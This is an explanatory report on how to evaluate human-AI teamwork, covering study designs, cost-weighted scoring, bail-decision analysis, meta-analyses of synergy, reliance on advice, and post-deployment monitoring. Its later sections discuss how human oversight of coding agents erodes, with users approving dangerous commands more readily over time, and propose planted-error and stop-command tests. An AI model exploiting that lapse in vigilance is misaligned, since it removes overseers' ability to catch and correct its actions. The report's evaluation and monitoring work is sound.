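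The order of the conditions can affect the results. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then another 50 with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619 and their time fell from 3,279 to 1,926 seconds. Some of the improvement could come from practice with the task and the software, and some from easier cases in the second half. Because everyone worked in the same order, the study can't separate these effects from the effect of the AI.

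Randomizing the order of conditions keeps practice and tiredness from systematically favoring one condition, and rotating the cases stops one condition from getting the easier ones. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) used both methods. In each clinical scenario, 15 readers shared 45 cases. Each reader judged three cases unaided, three with the DeepSeek model and three with a specialized agent. Three different readers judged each case, one in each condition. A programming study, *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), varied which of two tasks came first and whether participants started with or without AI, then randomly assigned participants to the four resulting sequences.

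Having the same people judge the same cases with and without AI keeps differences in skill and case difficulty out of the comparison, but people may remember a case or the AI's answer. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions, or evidence that a different gap is suitable. Moehring and colleagues left at least two weeks between sessions in their second design, where each radiologist read the same 60 cases in each of four sessions.

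Studies lose participants when the gap between sessions is long. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) enrolled 68 people in two sessions 28 days apart, and 17 didn't return for the second. If people who disliked the AI were more likely to leave, the results from the remaining 51 would make the AI look better than it was. The researchers found no statistically detectable effect of the first session on the second, but a test with 51 people could easily miss a modest effect.

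In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists read 100 cases without a model's prediction, then read them again with the prediction in the same week. The unaided reading always came first because the radiologists might otherwise have remembered the prediction. However, this meant they had the advantage of having already seen the cases when they did the aided reading.

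In the own-decision-first design, the benefits office's clerks decide each claim and then immediately see the agent's draft. Moehring and colleagues' third design was similar, except that radiologists finished all 50 cases without AI before reading them again with it. The office gets one decision without AI and one with it for every claim, without waiting four weeks or losing participants. But as Martin points out about the radiologists, this design combines access to AI with a second look at the case, so a clerk might catch a mistake even if the agent's draft were blank.

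The office can measure this by asking clerks to reconsider some extra claims without a draft. The agent's £8 fee pays for itself only if it adds at least 8/250, or 3.2 points, to the gain from an equally long second look. If a second look alone produces more than 4.8 of the 8 points, the office should pay for the second look and not for the agent.

Recording a decision first also changes how people work. Clerks may put less effort into that first decision because they know help is coming, which would make the agent look more useful than it is. They may also defend a decision they have written down, which would make the agent look less useful. The FDA recommends matching the test to the intended use. If people will consult the software only after their own reading, they should do so in the test. If the software will be available throughout, the evaluator should compare separate sessions with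 and without it.

### What to score besides accuracy

Evaluators should also record how long each decision takes under all three arrangements, because a slightly less accurate workflow may be worth using if it is much faster.

Costs put time and accuracy on the same scale. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that the usual test of synergy treats a tiny, expensive gain the same as a large, cheap one. They propose a net gain:

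net gain = gain over the better of the person and the AI − λ × cost of working together

The factor λ (lambda) is the smallest gain in accuracy that an institution will accept for each unit of cost. Institutions can reasonably choose different values, so an evaluator has to report and justify the one used.

In the benefits office, a wrong decision costs £250, so λ is 0.004 wrong decisions per pound. Compared with the clerks alone, the workflow avoids 8 wrong decisions per 100 claims, which saves £20 per claim for an added cost of £10. Compared with the agent alone, it avoids only 2 per 100, which saves £5 per claim, enough to pay for ten minutes of a clerk's time. Reading the draft takes four minutes, so unless clerks can make their own decisions in the remaining six, it would be cheaper to let the agent decide alone and pay to correct its extra mistakes. The law doesn't allow this, and the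 calculation leaves out the harm to claimants, but the office can use it to estimate what it pays for human judgment.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses a simpler version of this idea with Moehring and colleagues' data. It assigns a fixed cost to each X-ray a radiologist reads, with or without AI, and no cost when the AI decides alone. This is easy to apply, but it can't show whether the AI makes the radiologist faster or slower.

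Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that the agent alone wrongly refuses 6% of claims and wrongly pays 12%, while the workflow wrongly refuses 8% and wrongly pays 8%. The workflow makes fewer errors, 16% compared with 18%. But if a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the agent does less harm, with a weighted total of 6 × 3 + 12 = 30 compared with 8 × 3 + 8 = 32 for the workflow. The two are equal when a refusal does twice as much harm. Reporting this break-even ratio is more useful than choosing a single weight, because people who disagree about the harm can each see which system they should prefer.

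Ferrario and colleagues add that a team can outperform both the person and the AI and still be bad at the job, if each is even worse alone. An overall gain can also hide a loss on one group of cases. The office's 32 extra right decisions could be the net result of 40 more on routine claims and 8 fewer on hard ones, so its plan has a separate pass mark for the 100 hard claims.

### When a decision hides its own result

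The office can score every decision because senior officers worked out the right answer to each claim. In many jobs, the only evidence is what happens later, and the decision affects what anyone can observe. For example, a judge who demands cash bail never finds out what the arrestee would have done if released without it, whereas rearrests can be observed among those who were. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

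*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compare people, people with AI, and AI alone in this situation. It applies the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses age and criminal history to predict an arrestee's behavior. Its scores are combined with other information to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. In about half of the 1,891 first arrests in the data, chosen at random, judges saw the recommendation before deciding.

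The method relies on the random assignment. Because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, the share of people who would commit no new crime if released should be about the same in both groups. The researchers can count the people in this share who are released, but they can't directly count the rest, who get unnecessary cash bail. These two parts add up to the same total in both groups, so if the recommendation raises the share of people who are released and commit no new crime by 3 percentage points, it must lower the share who get unnecessary bail by 3 points. The researchers can therefore calculate how much the recommendation changes the judges' error rate without knowing the rate itself.

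The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Chance alone determines which cases come with a recommendation, and every case could have ended up in either group.
- Arrestees don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation, so it can affect their behavior only through the judge's decision.
- A recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decisions in others.

A randomized trial guarantees the first of these assumptions. The last is the easiest to doubt, because the same judge decided cases with and without recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make it more credible. A judge could still learn from the recommendations which facts matter and use that knowledge in cases without them, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the effect.

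The AI alone is harder to evaluate because it made no decisions in the trial. The researchers know whether people the judge released committed a new crime, including those from whom the formula would have demanded cash bail. But when the judge imposed cash bail on someone the formula would have released, they don't know what that person would have done under the formula's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues report in their preprint that this kind of disagreement occurred in 89 of the 943 cases without a recommendation. They calculated the best and worst possible results for such cases, which gives a range for the difference between the AI and the judge that narrows as the two agree more often.

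Judges agreed with the formula's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 75.5% when they had. The recommendation changed some decisions, but it didn't significantly reduce the judges' errors. Following the formula alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. The same was true of Llama 3, an old language model, when the researchers gave it the formula's inputs and asked it to decide. The trial hadn't used Llama 3, so the method can also test an AI system on data that have already been collected.

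Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the formula alone is less accurate than the judges, but for new crimes this depends on how much weight unnecessary bail gets. The judges were clearly better if unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a crime. With equal weights, neither was clearly better overall. The formula alone was not clearly better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

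The analysis used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present it as an illustration of the method. The method counts cash bail as right whenever the person would have committed a crime if released without it, even if bail did nothing to prevent the crime. Judging whether bail prevented a crime would require stronger assumptions about what each person would have done both with and without it.

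## What the comparisons have found, and why combinations fall short

In the benefits office's test, the workflow clearly beat the clerks working alone, but it may not have beaten the agent alone. In published experiments, people working with AI do better on average than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

### A meta-analysis run by AI agents

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the largest collection of these experiments. It is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies, and it covers people working with generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). The release of 26 October 2026 includes 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Each effect is one comparison on one measure, so a single experiment can supply several.

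| People with AI compared with | Effects | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| The better of the person and the AI alone | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

A g of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The negative figure means the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone.

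There is much less evidence on synergy, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these 54 may differ systematically from the rest. For example, researchers may test the AI alone mainly on tasks that it can finish unaided.

AI agents carried out most of the review. The researchers registered their criteria in advance and assembled 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. Agents then followed citations in both directions from every paper that qualified, which produced 15,495 records. One agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, using GPT-6 Astra, read the full papers, kept 420, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants. The process repeats on a schedule, so the totals will change as new studies appear.

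The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 drew its own samples of 30 and agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The disagreements on full papers arose because it couldn't open the paper. It found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers, but the true share of papers with such an error could still be almost 10%. Models from different companies can also make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't prove that both are right.

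The pooled gain over people alone, 0.53, may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, a common sign that disappointing small studies go unpublished. Removing outliers lowers it to 0.45 and moves the synergy figure from −0.35 to −0.20, which leaves the directions unchanged but makes the sizes less certain. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Because peer review takes months, many of the AI systems studied are probably older than those people use now.

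Comparing the combination with the better partner also biases the result slightly against the combination. Suppose a person and an AI are equally good, and an experiment has 40 results for each. One of them will look better by chance and become the baseline. On average, this lowers g by about 0.09 even if the combination is just as good as either partner. The bias shrinks when one partner is clearly better, so it can't explain most of the −0.35.

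More than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages are a poor forecast for any one workplace. It is more useful to ask what distinguishes the combinations that succeed.

### Which partner is stronger

The clearest answer comes from an earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and included only experiments that reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most used older AI that classified or predicted. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (pooled g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The 2026 analysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies, though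 the same researchers conducted both analyses with the same statistical model.

In the 2024 analysis, synergy depended strongly on who was better at the task:

| Better when working alone | Combination compared with the better partner (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One of the included papers, by Cabrera and colleagues, found both results in two tasks that used the same study design and an equally accurate AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel review task, people could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so they had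 little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

The kind of task also made a difference. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better partner (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better (g = 0.19). Only 34 effects came from creative tasks, so that gain could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creative work may be easier to share, because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then picked an answer.

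Margondai, Rader and colleagues caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that the 2024 figures mostly describe simple classifiers and may not apply to current models. The 2026 analysis removes much of that doubt because it covers only generative AI. Margondai and colleagues also describe an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 hardly improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

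### Six clinical settings

The two medical studies that Khosravi and Huo reanalyzed fit this pattern. They contain 8,723 reads, each a single clinician judging a single case. The reanalysis scores every judgment by the probability that the clinician or AI gave to a disease:

score = 1 − (stated probability − truth)²

The truth is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. A clinician who says 70% for a patient who has it scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The table gives the average gain in this score for clinicians with AI. The lower bounds follow from the published standard errors, which account for each clinician judging many cases.

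| Setting | Reads | Gain over the clinician alone | Lower bound | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, separate sessions, no patient history | 1,980 | 0.0056 | 0.0013 | −0.0175 |
| X-rays, separate sessions, with history | 1,977 | 0.0024 | −0.0027 | −0.0143 |
| X-rays, AI shown after a first reading, no history | 875 | 0.0185 | 0.0065 | −0.0246 |
| X-rays, AI shown after a first reading, with history | 875 | 0.0106 | −0.0019 | −0.0157 |
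| Skin cancer, AI advice | 1,508 | 0.0836 | 0.0660 | −0.0206 |
| Skin cancer, AI advice with explanations | 1,508 | 0.0713 | 0.0537 | −0.0328 |

Assisted clinicians beat unassisted ones on average in every setting, but the lower bound on the gain is above zero in only four. In both X-ray settings with a patient history, the gain could be due to chance. Khosravi and Huo describe the AI's lead over assisted clinicians as far larger than the standard errors. This is somewhat overstated, since the lead ranges from 1.9 to 3.2 standard errors, but the lead is still large enough to reject the claim that any of these workflows beat both the AI alone and unassisted clinicians.

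Four of the six settings come from the X-ray project that Moehring and colleagues ran, and the other two come from one study of skin cancer, so they aren't six independent pieces of evidence. Clinicians saw some cases more than once, and an earlier reading may have influenced a later one. The score may also favor the AI, because it rewards accurate probabilities and clinicians don't usually express a diagnosis as a percentage. The tests used past cases, so nobody could examine the patient or consult a colleague.

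### Programming tasks that need both partners

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found clear synergy on a set of programming tasks. Forty-five students and recent graduates, all regular users of coding agents, each attempted two tasks with the GitHub Copilot agent and two without AI, with an hour for each task. The researchers also ran the agent by itself on 450 tasks built from the same templates.

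| Who did the task | Solved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| Person with agent | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

Luo and colleagues selected tasks for their test that AI agents rarely solved. They took ordinary programming problems and added features that confused AI, such as vague requirements, diagrams and old code with little documentation. They kept a template only if a standard agent solved at most one of 20 tasks made from it, and each of several leading models solved at most one in ten. Almost any team of competent programmers would beat an agent on tasks selected this way.

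The comparison with people alone is more informative, because the selection didn't guarantee its result. People solved 28 of 90 tasks with the agent and 17 of 90 without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Evidently, an agent that nearly always fails at the whole task can still do useful parts of it. About half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed. The gain was largest on the hardest tasks, where the success rate rose from 6.7% to 23.3%. But the researchers had added tedious coding and unfamiliar software components to make working without AI inefficient, so the size of this gain also depends partly on their design.

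The benchmark therefore shows that synergy can occur, but it does not measure how common synergy is in ordinary programming. The result also depends on the models tested, which date from July 2025 or earlier. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that "collaboration necessity is model-relative". A newer agent may solve many of these tasks alone, and a person's help could then add little or even get in the way.

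### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

When a person has the final say, a combination can fall short because the person follows wrong advice or rejects right advice. An evaluator can't tell these faults apart by counting how often people end up agreeing with the AI. The benefits office's clerks ended up agreeing with 316 of the agent's 328 correct drafts, or 96%, but they had reached the same decision on 260 of those claims before they saw the draft.

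Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that leave out such cases. Both require the person to record a decision before seeing the advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong decisions changed to follow right advice / wrong decisions that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right decisions kept despite wrong advice / right decisions that met wrong advice

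The office recorded the clerks' first decisions, so it can calculate both. All the figures are invented.

| Before the clerk saw the draft | Claims | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 260 | 260 |
| Only the agent right | 68 | 56 |
| Only the clerk right | 44 | 20 |
| Neither right | 28 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 336 |

The clerks switched to the agent's draft in 56 of the 68 cases where it was right and they had first been wrong, a relative AI reliance of 82%. They kept their own decision in only 20 of the 44 cases where they had first been right and the agent was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 45%.

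If the clerks had always chosen correctly between their own decision and the draft, they would have been right on 372 of the 400 claims, or 93%. They were right on 36 fewer. In 24 of these cases, they abandoned a correct decision for a wrong draft, which cost the office £6,000 at £250 per wrong decision. In the other 12, they rejected a correct draft, which cost £3,000.

Making the clerks more suspicious of the agent in general would make things worse, because when only one of them is right, it is more often the agent. Suppose a warning made the clerks 10 percentage points less likely to switch whenever a draft contradicted them. They would keep about 4 more of their 44 right decisions but reject about 7 more of the 68 right drafts. The clerks instead need to become more selective about which drafts they accept.

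They are already somewhat selective about when to switch to the agent's answer. In the 112 cases where only they or only the agent was right, they switched 80 times and ended up with the right answer 76 times. Switching equally often but at random would have given about 61 right answers, and following the agent every time would have given 68.

The workflow beats the agent alone only if the clerks correct more wrong drafts than they reject right ones. Here they corrected 20 and rejected 12. This helps explain why synergy tends to disappear when the AI is much stronger. Suppose a new version of the agent is right on 376 claims instead of 328. There are now 92 claims where the agent is right and the clerk is wrong, and 20 where the clerk is right and the agent is wrong. If the clerks switch to the agent's answer or keep their own at the same rates as before, they adopt about 76 of the 92 right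 drafts and keep about 9 of their 20 right decisions. With no change in the clerks' judgment, the workflow gets 369 claims right, which is 33 more than before but 7 fewer than the new agent alone.

People's judgment might well change when they use an AI. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. They also cite a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions.

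The arithmetic doesn't explain why combinations did so well when the person was better than the AI at the task. People who gave up as many right decisions as the office's clerks did would do much worse after consulting a weaker AI. The people in those experiments must have kept their right decisions more often, which supports the idea that skill at a task also helps people judge advice about it.

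Even skilled people can't catch every error. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn, from random ones. If an agent always mishandles weekly wages, clerks can learn to check them. If its errors have no visible pattern, the best policy is to follow whichever partner is more accurate overall. The office's ceiling of 372 right decisions therefore measures what the clerks lost, but it isn't a realistic target.

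### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

In other settings, people reject advice too often. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice that was wrong half the time. Participants who saw only the advice followed it in 30% of the cases where they were wrong and the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, they kept 72% of their correct decisions.

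*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem. Its data come from the same project, with 227 radiologists, that supplied Khosravi and Huo's X-ray data. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The small gains in Khosravi and Huo's table come from a different analysis that covers only two of the project's three designs. Both analyses suggest the average benefit was close to zero.

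The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's predictions, but the effect on accuracy depended on the case. Seeing the prediction improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident ones less accurate. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI didn't have, did improve accuracy on average. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the prediction.

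Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those that correct use of probability would produce and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own information. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

An example shows how the second error can do harm. Suppose a disease is equally likely to be present or absent before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI's estimate is also 80%. If the two estimates are based on separate evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the right answer is still 80%. In that second case, a radiologist who gave the AI's evidence half its weight would multiply 4 by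 the square root of 4 and get odds of 8 to 1, or 89%, which is still too confident.

Giving the AI's prediction too little weight wastes some of its information, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that this error alone can't make people worse off than they would be without AI. Counting the same evidence twice can make them worse off, so showing people a more accurate prediction doesn't guarantee better decisions, even if they treat it cautiously.

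The study is limited in that its AI only classifies images and uses a method from 2019. Most of the diseases have no definitive test, so "accuracy" means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The researchers tried several other ways of building this standard and got similar results.

### Dividing the work

If people are bad at combining an AI's advice with their own judgment, one remedy is to have either the person or the AI decide each case alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign each X-ray to a radiologist, to the AI, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They weighed accuracy against the cost of the radiologist's time and treated the AI as free. The best assignment gave most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to the assisted radiologist. For example, the AI might decide cases where its prediction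 is nearly certain, while a radiologist decides the uncertain ones without seeing the prediction.

Another approach is to split each case into parts, with people handling some and AI handling others. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments that did this showed greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031). These are only associations, and experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The researchers also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, but it included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. Their average g was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

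Dividing the work is still the remedy that best fits the cause of the shortfall, because nobody has to choose between two complete answers. In the benefits office, the agent could gather the wage records and do the sums, while the clerk works out who belongs to the household. The clerk would still have to check the sums, but the agent would no longer present a finished decision with reasons for it.

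The office could also withhold drafts for types of claim on which clerks do better alone. It should identify those types using one set of claims and test the new arrangement on another, so that chance results don't make the arrangement look better than it is.

### Explanations

Explanations have a mixed record. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference. The 2026 analysis links them to greater augmentation (p = 0.002), but doesn't report such a link for synergy. Augmentation can rise just because people accept more advice from an AI that is better than they are.

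That seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% of the time without them. That difference could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

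Schemmer and colleagues had a more favorable result. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell only from 72% to 69%. They argue that participants can't simply have been following the AI more often, since self-reliance would then have dropped significantly. That conclusion is too strong, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest drop. The rise in AI reliance was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and participants with highlights were still right only 56% of the time on a question with two possible answers.

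*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led people to adopt more correct advice than explanations that only showed which features mattered. But people who saw examples kept fewer of their own correct decisions than people who saw no explanation. In the benefits office, such explanations would probably reduce the less serious error, rejecting correct advice, but worsen the more serious one, abandoning a correct decision.

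When an AI gives its help may matter as much as what that help contains. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight sleep specialists mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. Some had the AI's help from the start, and others used it to review their own finished work. In the review step, median performance was about 30% better when the help included explanations than when it didn't. But reviewing took longer, and most participants preferred help from the start. Eight people are too few to settle the question, and this measure of performance used the same clinical standard that had trained the AI, which favors anyone who follows the AI.

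### Training and feedback

People can't learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice.

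| Studies in the 2024 meta-analysis | Effects | Combination compared with the better partner (Hedges' g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because explanations give people details to check, and feedback teaches them which details suggest a mistake. For example, a clerk who learns that three drafts with weekly wages were wrong can start checking the explanation of the wage calculation in the next draft.

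This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is weak. The positive result is based on 24 effects, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to go without, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or better participants. The direction of the effect held when Berger and colleagues checked a dozen other features one at a time, but they still call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Feedback also has to be accurate and prompt, and people in many workplaces don't learn for months, if ever, whether a decision was right.

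Agarwal and colleagues' calculations also give a reason to try training. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own information, many more cases would go to a radiologist working with AI. This estimates the value of better judgment but doesn't show that training can produce it.

The benefits office already knows the correct answers to its past claims, so giving clerks feedback would cost it little. It could show half its clerks the correct decision after each practice claim, then compare the two groups' relative self-reliance. If training led clerks to keep 10 more of their 44 correct decisions without rejecting more correct drafts, the office would save £2,500 on every 400 claims.

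Another test with 400 ordinary claims would be too small to detect such an improvement. Each group would have only about 22 of the relevant claims, so a rise would have to be about 40 percentage points or more for the office to detect it reliably. The office would learn more from a set in which half of the drafts are wrong, as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. Any extra alertness from seeing so many wrong drafts would affect both groups, so the comparison would still be fair.

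## Measuring after deployment

The benefits office's results come from 20 clerks using one version of the agent on 400 claims. Once the agent is in daily use, the supplier will update it, the clerks will get used to it and the claims will change, so the office has to keep measuring.

### Why results go stale

An update can suddenly change how people supervise a system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several plans would use an automated check instead. Findings from July about how carefully people read approval requests would have applied to few of those sessions in September.

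Users also change over time, sometimes by becoming less careful. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Most requests concern routine commands, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked through them faster from the start, and Anthropic published the figures to justify its new default. Still, a test in which each clerk reads five drafts can't show how carefully clerks will read after hundreds of drafts.

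People may also have more to check than they did in the test. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

The mix of tasks can also change after deployment. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Such a shift can change an overall score even if performance on each type of task stays the same. For example, a workflow that gets 90% of routine cases and 70% of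 hard ones right will score 85% if a quarter of the cases are hard, and 80% if half of them are.

### When to repeat each test

Repeating every test after every change would cost too much, so the office decides in advance which events trigger which tests. These triggers are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Test | Repeat it when |
|---|---|
| Completion, time and questionnaires | The screen changes, or a quarter of the clerks are new |
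| Planted errors | The model or the layout of its reasons changes, or average reading time falls below 2 minutes; otherwise every three months |
| Reports of obstacles | The model, its instructions or its data sources change |
| Corrections and stop commands | The model, its tools or its permissions change |
| Comparison with clerks alone and the agent alone | The model or the benefit rules change, or hard claims rise from 25% to 35% of the caseload; otherwise every year |

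Suppliers don't always announce updates. The office can detect many of them by running the agent on the same 100 old claims every week and counting how many decisions differ from the previous week's. It first needs to run one fixed version several times to measure how many decisions vary without an update.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a weekly check has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If the office acts only on alarms in two consecutive weeks, that chance falls to about 11%, but the office reacts a week later.

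The office could continue using planted errors after release by occasionally putting a faulty draft in a clerk's normal queue, provided that the software blocks any decision based on it before it reaches a claimant. Clerks should know that this happens but not when. Because such drafts would be rare, they would test everyday vigilance better than the pre-release exercise did.

### What usage logs show

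Logs are cheap to collect and cover all users, including those who would never volunteer for a study. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used them to study how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning that Claude could act without asking permission. The share was over 40% among people with 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

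Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason work had stopped. The table shows the most common reasons.

| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
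| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

In at least 14% of interruptions, the user already had enough help or wanted to take over, so an interruption is not necessarily a failure. Controlled interruption tests such as InterruptBench cover only changes to the request, so they leave out some common reasons people step in.

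These figures come from the company that sells Claude Code, and the company's own model classified the reasons. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying sessions to check. Nearly all the sessions involved software, which people can test before using it, unlike a clerk's decision about benefits.

Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, but independent data show the opposite. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Neither dataset represents users in general. The SWE-chat programmers were early adopters of a new logging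 tool, and about 16% of all the sessions came from the toolmaker's own project.

Baumann and colleagues also counted objections that people typed after the agent had finished, such as corrections and reports that something was still broken. These followed about 46% of prompts. An evaluator who counted only interruptions would have missed most of the times users were dissatisfied.

### What a rising interruption rate means

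Anthropic interprets the rise from 5% to 9% as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. But Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. It treats this fall as good news too. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the rate alone is not enough to establish either.

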